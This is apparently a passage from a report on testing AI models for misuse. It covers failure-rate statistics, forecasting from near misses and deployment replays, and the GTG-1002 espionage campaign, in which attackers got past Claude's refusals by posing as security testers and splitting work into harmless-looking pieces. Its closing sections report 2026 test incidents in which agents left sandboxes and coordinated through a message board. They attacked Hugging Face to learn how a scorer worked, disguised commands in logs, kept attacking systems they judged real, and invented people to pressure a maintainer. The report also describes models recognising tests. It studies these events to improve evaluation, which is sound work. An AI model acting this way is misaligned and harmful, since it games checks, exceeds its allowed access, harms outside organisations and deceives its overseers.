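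These results assume that the company knows which messages come from the same person. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) explains that a company can miss an attack if it treats one attacker as several people, and that innocent requests can look like parts of an attack if it groups unrelated customers together. Even with perfect grouping, the company would see only the work done on its own models, not what the attacker does with an open-weight model at home.

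Providers could detect some of this misuse by exchanging information. In the invoice fraud, one provider might see research on forty suppliers while another sees forty letters about new bank details. Neither has much reason to act on its own evidence, but together they could recognise the scheme. However, they would have to share data about customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong, and one company's mistaken suspicion could lead every provider to cut somebody off. Companies could start by exchanging descriptions of attack patterns without names or messages, which would reveal less about customers but would also be slower to stop a particular fraud.

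Even with these measures, test results can become outdated. Jones and colleagues advise developers to keep testing a model for as long as it is in use, because each new model can be combined with existing ones. A model that was safe alongside the open-weight models available in March may need stronger safeguards by September, so a developer who plans to publish a model's weights has to allow for later combinations before release.

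## Estimating rare failures from a limited number of tests

Testers can run only a limited number of tests, but people may use the released model billions of times. A failure that never appeared in testing can therefore happen many times after release.

Suppose a failure means that the model gives harmful help it should have refused, and that this happens in a share *p* of uses. The chance that *n* independent tests all come back clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is about 3/*n*, that chance is 5 percent, and a higher *p* makes it smaller still. So after *n* clean tests,

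**95 percent upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n**

If an AI system passes ten thousand tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be 0.03 percent, or 300,000 failures in a billion similar uses. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests can't establish that. To lower this upper bound to one failure per billion uses, a developer would need three billion tests without a failure.

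The rule works only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a model's reliability relative to the mix of tasks people give it, and leaves out agents because memory and tools link each of their tasks to the next. Suppose the 10,000 clean tests are 100 agent sessions of 100 steps each. If the steps in a session tend to succeed or fail together, the developer has closer to 100 independent tests, and the bound rises toward 3 percent.

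### Forecasting from near misses

A model that refuses a harmful request in one test can also comply with it in another, because language models choose their words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models. When Llama-3.1-8B picked the most likely word at every step, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them.

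*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses near misses to forecast failures that testing did not produce. It measures each prompt's "elicitation probability", the chance that a single answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. A prompt that produces the behaviour one time in 10,000 will almost certainly not do so in an ordinary test, but it is more worrying than one that produces it one time in a trillion.

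The next step relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The researchers convert each probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. They then look at *S*(ψ), the share of prompts that score above ψ. For the highest scores, they expect roughly a straight line:

**log S(ψ) = aψ + b**

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. Among *n* prompts, the highest score should lie near the level that one prompt in *n* exceeds, where *S* is 1/*n*. Solving for that level, *Q*(*n*), gives the forecast:

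**Q(n) = −(log n + b) ÷ a**

(The paper prints a minus sign before *b*, apparently by mistake.)

This means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the logarithm of the highest success probability by the same factor. In a hypothetical case, the best of 100 prompts works one time in 10⁶, and the best of 1,000 works one time in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, so each further tenfold increase should cut it by a third of its current value. The best of 10,000 prompts would then work about one time in 460, and the best of 100,000 about one time in 60. A developer could forecast this after testing only 1,000 prompts, none of which worked more than one time in 10,000.

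Harm doesn't require any single prompt to work well. If *n* prompts each get one answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

**1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)**

With a million prompts that each work one time in a million, this comes to 63 percent.

### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method on misuse, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability that any single prompt in a set of 10,000 to 90,000 would elicit a harmful output. To save time, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is much lower than the probability that the model gives any useful answer.

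The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, but their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. The forecasts outside the factor of ten must therefore have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, however, so even these misses were small in absolute terms. When the researchers went from 900 prompts to 90,000, the share of forecasts within a factor of ten rose to 86 percent. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too low 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the new method.

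In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of information. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly forecast whether any prompt would elicit that information more than half the time.

Sampling so many answers is expensive, but Angell and colleagues found a method that needs fewer. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, sample answers from that version, and correct for how much more likely the alteration made each one. Suppose the unsafe version gives a particular harmful answer one time in 5 and the real model gives it one time in 10,000. Each appearance then counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. If the answer appears 100 times in 500 samples, the estimate is 100 ÷ 2,000 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000, which matches the real model's rate. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10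 to 20 times fewer answers, but it requires access to the model's weights.

The estimates also depended heavily on how a request was worded. The researchers had another AI model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19 percent with the worst rewording. Forecasts for unseen prompts were accurate, but this was a fairly easy test because those prompts came from the same pool of rewordings as the sample.

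Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method of Jones and colleagues on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public dataset of chats. They forecast the highest probability, across prompts, that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen to show a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the other 2,050.

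A forecast can fail like this when the sample lacks a rare but dangerous kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum studied this problem using a set in which 0.32 percent of the prompts were specially optimised attacks. A sample of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while the remaining 891 usually contained at least one. When the sample contained none, the line through its highest scores was based only on ordinary prompts. Jones and colleagues may have got better results because their prompts came from an AI model following one set of instructions, which probably made them more uniform than prompts from thousands of real people.

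Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model so that its near misses predict its worst failures. In the experiment with the optimised attacks, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. But they have tested it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters, and they warn that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer.

### Replaying past conversations with a new model

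Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, draw on OpenAI's large supply of real prompts. They take a conversation with an earlier model, remove identifying details, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. AI graders then count known kinds of failure and look for new ones. The share of bad replies serves as the forecast of the failure rate after release. Once the model is released, the same graders check real conversations with it.

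The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, the researchers made forecasts in 20 categories, some about forbidden content and others about the model's own misconduct. The table gives some of these forecasts in failures per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Previous model, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed |
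|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.2 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| "Calculator hacking" | – | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Even the low rates matter at scale. A rate of 15.9 per 100,000 means 159,000 such replies in a billion.

The worst forecast, for calculator hacking, was too low by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, the model does sums with its web browser while acting as if it had searched for something. This behavior isn't misuse, but the reason for the error also matters for misuse tests. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the replay and the real service, including how tools behaved. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the service, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

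When a failure rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right 84 percent of the time. In the categories that allowed a comparison, they were right 92 percent of the time, while OpenAI's usual tests with deliberately difficult prompts were right 54 percent of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no more accurate on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same, although they were more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories. The researchers also improved their procedure and made the final forecasts after GPT-5.4 came out, but before they looked at the results.

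Outsiders can try a rougher version of this method using prompts from the public WildChat dataset, though typical errors grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The results could still help an institute compare models from several companies without seeing anyone's private conversations.

The replay has a limit similar to the 3/*n* rule. The researchers assumed that they would notice any new kind of failure that appeared at least ten times in their audit. With about 700,000 conversations, they could rule out only new kinds of failure more common than roughly one in 35,000 conversations. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10 percent chance of appearing even once in a million replays.

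### Models that recognise a test

Replaying real conversations also helps with the problem that a model may recognise a test and behave better because of it. Running more tests can't solve this, because even 10,000 clean results may be weak evidence of how the model behaves with real users.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of the records from ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.38 percent of those from real conversations. The format often made a test recognizable, for example an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". In some of the real conversations it mislabelled, users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

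The researchers also examined the model's written reasoning, because a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. In tests designed to tempt it into cheating or scheming, the model reasoned about how someone might be monitoring or grading it in 62 to 76 percent of cases, compared with 0.12 percent of real conversations. These thoughts also seemed to influence its decisions more often in those tests than in the replays.

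In the replays, all three measures of test awareness stayed within a factor of 2.6 of their levels in real use. Agents are harder to replay because a copied conversation does not include the files and websites that the agent used. For coding agents, the researchers gave another AI model the original files and records of earlier tool use and had it imitate the tools. A model that tried to tell the imitated tools from the real ones then did no better than chance.

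Deliberately difficult tests are still necessary. A realistic misuse test needs an openly harmful request, and such requests are rare in ordinary conversations. Testers can make the request look less like part of a test, for instance by placing it in the middle of a long, untidy conversation, as someone misusing the system might.

### Spending tests where failure would do most harm

The methods so far treat every failure of a given kind alike, but a tester with a small budget may want to find the most harmful ones first. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, studied this using 824 recorded trials of an airline-booking AI agent on 70 tasks. They compared ways of choosing which trials to look at. They gave each task a harm score of 5 if it involved an irreversible action, 4 if it changed a booking and needed payment or confirmation, 3 for other changes, and 1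 for looking something up.

Suppose a tester has early estimates for three tasks:

| Task | Failure rate | Harm score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a flight | 40% | 1 | 0.4 |
| Change a passenger's name | 20% | 3 | 0.6 |
| Cancel a booking irreversibly | 10% | 5 | 0.5 |

A tester who chose tasks by failure rate alone would keep testing the lookup. Weighting each rate by harm puts the name change first, the cancellation second and the lookup last. The failure rate estimates are uncertain at first, so the researchers' best method draws a plausible rate for each task at random, multiplies it by the task's harm score, and tests the task with the highest product. A task with few trials has a wide range of plausible rates, so it is still tested occasionally. The method also learns from similar tasks, for example whether tasks involving payments tend to fail.

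Spreading 50 trials evenly across tasks found 24.9 percent of the harm-weighted failures that a tester with perfect foresight could have found. Allocating them by failure rate alone found 66.5 percent. Adding the harm score raised this to 82.1 percent, and the full method reached 86.1 percent. Much of the gain came from avoiding tasks that never failed, which took up 34 percent of trials when they were spread evenly and 2.8 percent under the full method. With 700 trials, spreading them evenly found 81 percent.

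The study covered a single set of tasks, and its failures were mistakes in customer service, not misuse. Its harm scale, which runs from 1 to 5, is also too narrow for extreme scenarios. The invented attack on sixty hospitals would cost roughly 3,000 times as much as one successful invoice fraud, but its harm score could be at most five times as high. If testers weighted failures by actual losses, the hospital attack would deserve attention first even if it were 1,000 times less likely to succeed.

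When testers concentrate on harmful cases, the share of failures they find no longer estimates the share in real use. They have to correct for having picked the dangerous cases, as Angell and colleagues do for their unsafe model. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies a similar correction to benchmarks that models rarely fail, and measures error rates of 0.01 to 0.1 percent with a relative error of about 1 percent. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn against treating a little-tested task as safe. None of their tasks had more than 17 trials, and even 17 trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 16 percent.

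### Misusers do not behave like a sample

All the forecasts depend on future use resembling the sample. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They reach rare responses in stages, for instance by finding the most extreme tenth of prompts, generating more like them, and taking the most extreme tenth again. Three such stages reach one prompt in 1,000. With as few as 200 queries, they estimated how often a prompt would make a model write an extremely long answer. But the probabilities changed substantially with the source of the prompts, which they had generated artificially. They therefore present their figures as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as rates for real use.

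A misuser looks for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. Suppose one prompt in 100 million does so. Ordinary users would send about ten such prompts in a billion. But if one person finds a working prompt and posts it online, 10,000 people may use it the next day, and the original rate would no longer predict how often the safeguards fail. Jones and colleagues assume that attackers do not adapt to the model. They also point out that a deliberate search can find failures too rare to occur in practice. A misuser can run the same search, so this objection is fair only for ordinary users.

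If a developer lets its chatbot make payments for the first time, no past conversation contains a payment, so a replay will find no false payments, however great the danger. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that replays may miss risks from new tools, even when sampling favours dangerous cases. Their graders also judged only the last reply in each conversation, so a project divided into harmless-looking pieces, like those of Kothamasu and colleagues, could pass through without any reply being flagged.

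Forecasts from samples are therefore most useful for frequent misuse, such as harassment or routine requests for help with crime, by people who behave much as they did before. They can show whether a new model will reduce or worsen these problems, and roughly how many bad replies to expect. Developers need written scenarios for attackers who adapt, new tools, combinations of models, and harms that a single capable person could cause. The number of people who would attempt such an attack has to come from other evidence, often expert estimates like those in the study of nine cyber attacks.

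Testers can also combine the two approaches. For the hospital scenario, they could have an AI model play the five criminals and write 1,000 requests they might send, then measure how often each request works and extend the results to 100,000 requests. The forecast would then describe the attackers in the scenario instead of the average user, but it would still be too low if the real criminals thought of a kind of request that the AI model never wrote. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release, when the developer can see what people send, and updating the forecast as new kinds of prompt appear. The developer of an open-weight model would see almost none of these prompts.

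## A real espionage campaign compared with earlier tests

Developers can also check their tests against what people later did with the model, but they seldom publish enough about serious misuse for outsiders to do the same. The fullest public case is a spying campaign that Anthropic discovered in September 2025 and described two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic and its partners had tested Claude's hacking ability earlier that year, so readers can compare those tests with the campaign.

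### What Anthropic says happened

Anthropic calls the attackers GTG-1002 and says with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored them. They targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, and VentureBeat reported four.

The attackers had built software around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. This software split each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude, which surveyed networks, looked for weaknesses, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data they found. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source programs that security professionals also use.

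Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to move from surveying a network to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to take. Anthropic's shorter announcement speaks of perhaps four to six such decisions per hacking campaign. (The company corrected this announcement a day later. It had claimed thousands of requests per second, when it meant thousands of requests, often several per second.)

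The percentage depends on what one counts. In one example from the report, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for 2 to 10 minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for 5 to 20 minutes. The operator's share of the time was therefore about 1 to 14 percent. But those minutes included the decision to break in at all, and the calculation leaves out the work of building the software.

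Claude also frequently overstated its findings and occasionally invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to check its claims, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### What outsiders could check

All of this comes from Anthropic's own account. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let other defenders recognise the same attackers, and that existing defences already detect the techniques it describes. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that the best incident reports include such evidence. BleepingComputer quotes another researcher, Daniel Card, who called the report "marketing guff". Anthropic's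 head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told CyberScoop that the company had shared the indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer.

Other critics doubted how much the AI had done alone, as in Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025). SC Media questioned how the AI could be so autonomous if people had to validate its results. It also noted that a handful of successes in 30 is a rate of only 10 to 17 percent, and that Anthropic had not explained how it identified the attackers.

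Logan Graham, who runs Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, explained under oath in December some of the reasons the company linked the campaign to China. According to the hearing record, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026), the attackers' system for hiding their location left technical evidence, their targets matched known Chinese interests, and they kept Chinese working hours, including lunch breaks and national holidays. This is more than the original report offered, but it is still Anthropic's interpretation of evidence that outsiders cannot examine. Graham also used the hearing to argue for limits on chip sales to China, so the company had a political interest in the conclusion. MITRE, whose catalogue of attacks now lists the campaign, writes more cautiously of a "likely China nexus". Its entry closely follows Anthropic's account and doesn't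 seem to be independent confirmation.

If the AI did only half the work, the campaign is weaker evidence of the model's ability. It would still show that attackers broke into real organisations with the help of a model trained to refuse such work. The developer seems unlikely to have invented this, because it is embarrassing for the company.

### The model and its tests

Anthropic does not say which version of Claude the attackers used. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out on 29 September, about two weeks after Anthropic detected the campaign. The attackers therefore probably used Claude Opus 4 or Sonnet 4, both released in May 2025, or Opus 4.1, an update from August. The closest match is the system card for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. (A system card is the document in which a developer publishes a model's test results.)

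Its cyber tests included 48 challenges from an outside company, in areas such as breaking into websites, cracking codes and attacking networks. Opus 4 solved 31 and Sonnet 4 solved 25, according to Irregular's *From Scripts to Strategy*. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) reports that the tests ranged from single puzzles to simulations of complex networks, and that Opus 4 had become much better at changing its approach when something failed.

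Anthropic also reported on a study in which several companies' models, including older versions of Claude, attacked ten simulated networks using only known vulnerabilities. No model completed a multistage attack on any of them without Incalmo, a toolkit that researchers had built partly for these networks. CyberScoop reported that Sonnet 4.5's test results, published after Anthropic had detected the campaign, still showed "a critical gap" in the model's ability to run mostly autonomous attacks from start to finish.

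| | Tests in 2025 | The campaign, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Separate puzzles and simulated networks, many with 25 to 50 machines | About 30 real organisations, several at once |
| Techniques | Known vulnerabilities in the ten-network study | No fundamentally new techniques |
| Software around the model | None, or a toolkit built for the study | A custom framework that ran ordinary open-source tools |
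| Human help | Little or none during the attack | Approval at a few important points |
| Success | Solving the puzzle or completing the attack | Useful data from any of the targets |
| Conclusion or result | Rapid progress, but not mostly autonomous attacks | 80 to 90 percent of the work automated, a handful of intrusions |

The campaign does not strictly contradict the tests, because a model that cannot run an attack alone may still do most of the work for somebody who steps in five times.

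### Was it the ability, the scenario or the safeguards?

The testers had measured most of the individual skills, but they seem not to have measured how far a skilled group could get with its own software around the model and a person to approve the difficult decisions. There was already some evidence that such software mattered, because the models' results in the ten-network study depended so much on the toolkit. Anthropic later scored real misuse cases by risk and gave this campaign the maximum of 100. Its attackers were set apart by their software, as they had not used an unusual number of techniques. The gap in testing was mainly a failure of elicitation, and the need for special software has since shrunk. Sonnet 4.5 could attack a minority of the simulated networks with standard tools alone, according to an Anthropic post that RedGem reproduces.

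A small test can also miss a success rate that is low but good enough for spies with 30 targets. If the attackers got into four of 30 organisations, they succeeded 13 percent of the time. Testers who tried a model with that success rate on ten similar networks would fail every time in about one of four such tests.

Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic had written a scenario in which a state group attacks 30 organisations at once while posing as security testers, because the company did not publish one. Its safety policy at the time already mentioned extensive, hard-to-detect network intrusions as a possible danger. In June 2025 it had also identified an attacker who used Claude during break-ins but directed it much more closely than the attackers did in the espionage campaign. Anthropic had seen cyber ability double in six months in its evaluations and expected more progress, but was struck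 by how quickly attackers used it at scale.

Other forecasters may have missed this path too. In Murray and colleagues' study of nine cyber attacks, the simulated experts expected AI to reduce the harm from state espionage, and thought the risk of police attention would discourage extra attacks. But a foreign government has little to fear from the police, and Graham estimated that one operator with Claude did the work of a ten-person team. One campaign can't refute an estimate of average harm, and the spies in the study had a single, much harder target. Still, the assumption that police attention would discourage extra attacks should be re-examined.

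Neither Claude's refusals nor the checks on accounts stopped the attackers, at least at first. According to Graham's testimony in the House Committee on Homeland Security record, the attackers told Claude that they were conducting ethical security tests. They divided the work into harmless-looking pieces, spread it over many accounts and disguised where their traffic came from.

Automated monitoring eventually raised an alarm that led people to investigate within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Anthropic then took ten days to map the operation, banning accounts as it found them, so some accounts could have stayed active for more than three weeks. A test that counts refusals in single conversations can't measure this delay. A better test would let a red team use many accounts to run a whole campaign against practice networks, and count how many networks the team enters before monitoring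 staff close its last account.

### Writing the forecast down first

After an attack, it is easy to find a sentence in an old document that seems to have predicted it. A developer can avoid this kind of hindsight by recording specific forecasts before release. The forecast "Criminals may use this model for hacking" is so vague that it can hardly turn out wrong. A more useful one might be "There is a 10 percent chance that, within six months, we will find a group that used this model against at least ten organisations and had it do most of the work."

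The staff who investigate misuse would then describe each case in the same terms as the scenarios, including the actor, the target, the steps and the AI's part. They would also record the exact model version and which safeguards were active. If no scenario matched the case, they would write a new one. If a scenario existed but the model had failed its test, they would examine how the test had tried to elicit the ability. If the test had predicted the ability, they would look at how the attackers got past the safeguards.

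The outcome of a single forecast is weak evidence of the forecaster's accuracy, since events with a 10 percent probability do happen. If a developer makes 20 forecasts at 10 percent each, it should expect about two to come true. If the probabilities were right and the events independent, six or more would come true only about 1 percent of the time, so six would be a good reason to raise the estimates for the next model.

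Test scenarios should also include near misses. GTG-1002 failed to enter most of its targets, and Anthropic has not published a breakdown of these failures. If they happened because Claude invented passwords, a more reliable model might succeed, so testers should repeat the scenario with every new version. If the targets had already fixed their known flaws, a more reliable model might not help attackers much unless it could also find new ones.

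OpenAI could check the forecasts in its replay study because bad replies in ordinary conversations are common enough to count. Campaigns like GTG-1002 are much rarer, so to check forecasts of them, developers would have to collect forecasts across several models and preferably several companies.

### The threat reports of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, ranging from espionage and fraud to biological misuse. It compares the new cyber cases with GTG-1002 and finds that GTG-1002's way of working has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, including lone individuals. Free software now reproduces much of what the 2025 attackers had to build. For each case, the company also tries to judge uplift by how much AI added to the attackers' speed, scale and depth.

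Several cases would make good additions to a set of test scenarios. A Russian-speaking espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products recognised its malware, and to rebuild any that was recognised. A tester could use this case to measure how long a new defence remains useful. In another case, a lone political activist spent a month using access keys stolen from paying customers, so any suspicious activity seemed to come from those customers. A scenario in which criminals only open fake accounts would miss this.

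Criminals attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, partly to reach an unreleased Claude model. They tried more than a dozen routes to it, and all failed. A test scenario in which an attacker gets a model before its safeguards are ready is therefore no longer far-fetched.

Outsiders can check one of Anthropic's predictions. Graham told Congress in December 2025 that GTG-1002 had used no new methods of attack, but that models could become good enough to produce them. By the following September, Anthropic reported that a group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, had used Claude to find several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Graham was right about the direction, but he had said only that it was "very possible", without giving a date or a probability, so nobody can say how good the forecast was.

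The September report explains what the attackers did in these cyber cases and says that Anthropic used the lessons to strengthen its safeguards, but it doesn't compare the cases with what the system cards had concluded. It also names only the model families (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus), not the versions, which makes that comparison difficult for anyone else.

The forecasts appear separately, in the Risk Reports that Anthropic began publishing in February 2026. In these, the company assesses how far its models pose catastrophic risks, given their abilities and the protections in place. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes the August edition as organised by threat model, with a forward-looking section. Each new edition could begin by listing the previous one's judgements and the misuse found since. This would take little extra work, because the company already writes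 reports on both.

Google's evidence is consistent with Anthropic's. Royal Hansen, a Google security executive, told the House Committee on Homeland Security that state-backed groups had until recently used AI mostly for routine tasks such as research and troubleshooting. During 2025, Google found malware that called AI models during an attack to write or disguise its code. Hansen did not say whether Google's tests had predicted this change in attackers' behavior.

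### The cases nobody detects

Developers learn only about the misuse they catch on their own services. Suppose 80 careless groups and 20 careful ones misuse a model, and the developer detects 40 of the careless groups but only one of the careful ones. Careful groups would then make up a fifth of the total but only about 2 percent of the known cases, and they may well be the more dangerous ones.

Companies then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its report covers the most notable and novel activity, not typical misuse. Published cases therefore tend to be striking, and they also tend to involve clumsy attackers, who are easier to detect. There is no reason to expect these two biases to cancel out. A larger number of cases can also result from better monitoring rather than more crime.

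The same problem affects reassuring findings. Among the report's cases, Anthropic found only one misuse of its most capable Mythos and Fable models, in which people used a model's answers to train another model. This may be because the models' stronger safeguards worked, but the models were also newer, fewer people could use some of them, and a very careful attacker might have escaped notice.

Even with perfect monitoring, a developer would learn little about the risk of an extreme event from a year without one. Suppose it thinks the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is equally likely to be 2 percent or 0.1 percent. After a year without an attack, its confidence in the higher estimate should fall only from 50 to 49.5 percent. After an attack, that confidence should rise to about 95 percent, but too late to prevent the harm. Attacks that get through some of the necessary steps are more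 common than complete catastrophes, so developers can learn more by recording how far each one got and what stopped it.

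## Tests in 2026 that reached real companies

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of several organisations while taking hacking tests. Developers and a government institute had set the tests to find out what the models could do, and some of the agents continued the exercise on the internet. These incidents were not misuse, because no malicious user had directed the agents and nobody intended the harm. They are relevant to misuse testing because the tests harmed outsiders, and because the testers' scenarios had left out coordination between agents, which a criminal could set up deliberately.

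### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could turn software flaws into working attacks, to help it choose suitable safeguards. It used ExploitGym, a collection of 898 hacking tasks, and ran the models without the filters that customers get. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, which did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and never meant to release it. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an environment closed off from other systems and the internet.

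On 8 July, agents began leaving messages for each other on a shared internal service. Researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what followed. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reports that these agents ran code in 41 parts of Hugging Face's live data service and downloaded four private code repositories.

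Many of these agents were stuck. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible because the flaw can't be exploited. The 198 tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that came up on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear there as a solved one. Agents also joined in more often the longer OpenAI let them work.

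Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers, so they kept looking for a way to fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI says they were looking for solutions. If METR is right, keeping the solutions off the internet would not have prevented the attack.

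The agents also divided up the work. One of them sent about 10 percent of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results would help the others. METR found that the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone. A test that scores each agent separately would therefore understate what a criminal could do with several hundred of them.

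The investigation had limits. It covered mainly one week, and OpenAI could remove non-public information. The researchers also relied heavily on AI agents, which they say are often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. METR found that some of those transcripts were false, because agents had disguised commands in about 7 percent of the ones it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. METR and OpenAI may be describing different records, but either way, testers need a log that the agents cannot write to.

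### Two months of warnings

Agents left their first note on the shared service on 12 May. Two weeks later, an internal team at OpenAI noticed that agents were messaging each other and had accessed the internet, which was forbidden. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and advised that the run could continue. On 4 July, the shared service broke down, and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and the next day the agents had a new message board.

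Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. That is fair, although people did investigate the June and July alarms. They treated the problem as a fault in one piece of software and fixed it. OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize the messages' significance at the time.

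Hugging Face found the break-in itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July, after an alarm about its systems led its staff to stolen Hugging Face passwords.

### The incidents at Anthropic and the UK institute

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look through 141,006 of its own cyber test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during tests that Anthropic ran with the security company Irregular, the earliest in April. The instructions described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

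In one test, the invented target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and continued even after concluding in its reasoning that the system was real. In another test, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour. It had considered in its reasoning whether it was on the real internet, but took the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was staged. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the victim was real. Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training, though it concedes that Mythos 5 went further than it should have.

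In late July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It deliberately connected the agents to the internet because a human attacker would have a connection too. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

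Google and Meta have disclosed cases as well. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security firm Mitiga counts roughly 30 accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between July and October of unauthorised actions during training or tests. In about half, the actions reached an outside party. The executive's own tally is over 80, but Mitiga has an interest in the problem looking large.

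### What was wrong with the tests

All three testers had left a route to the internet. AISI did so on purpose and Anthropic by accident. OpenAI had blocked direct access, but its agents could all reach a service that supplied them with software, and that service had internet access.

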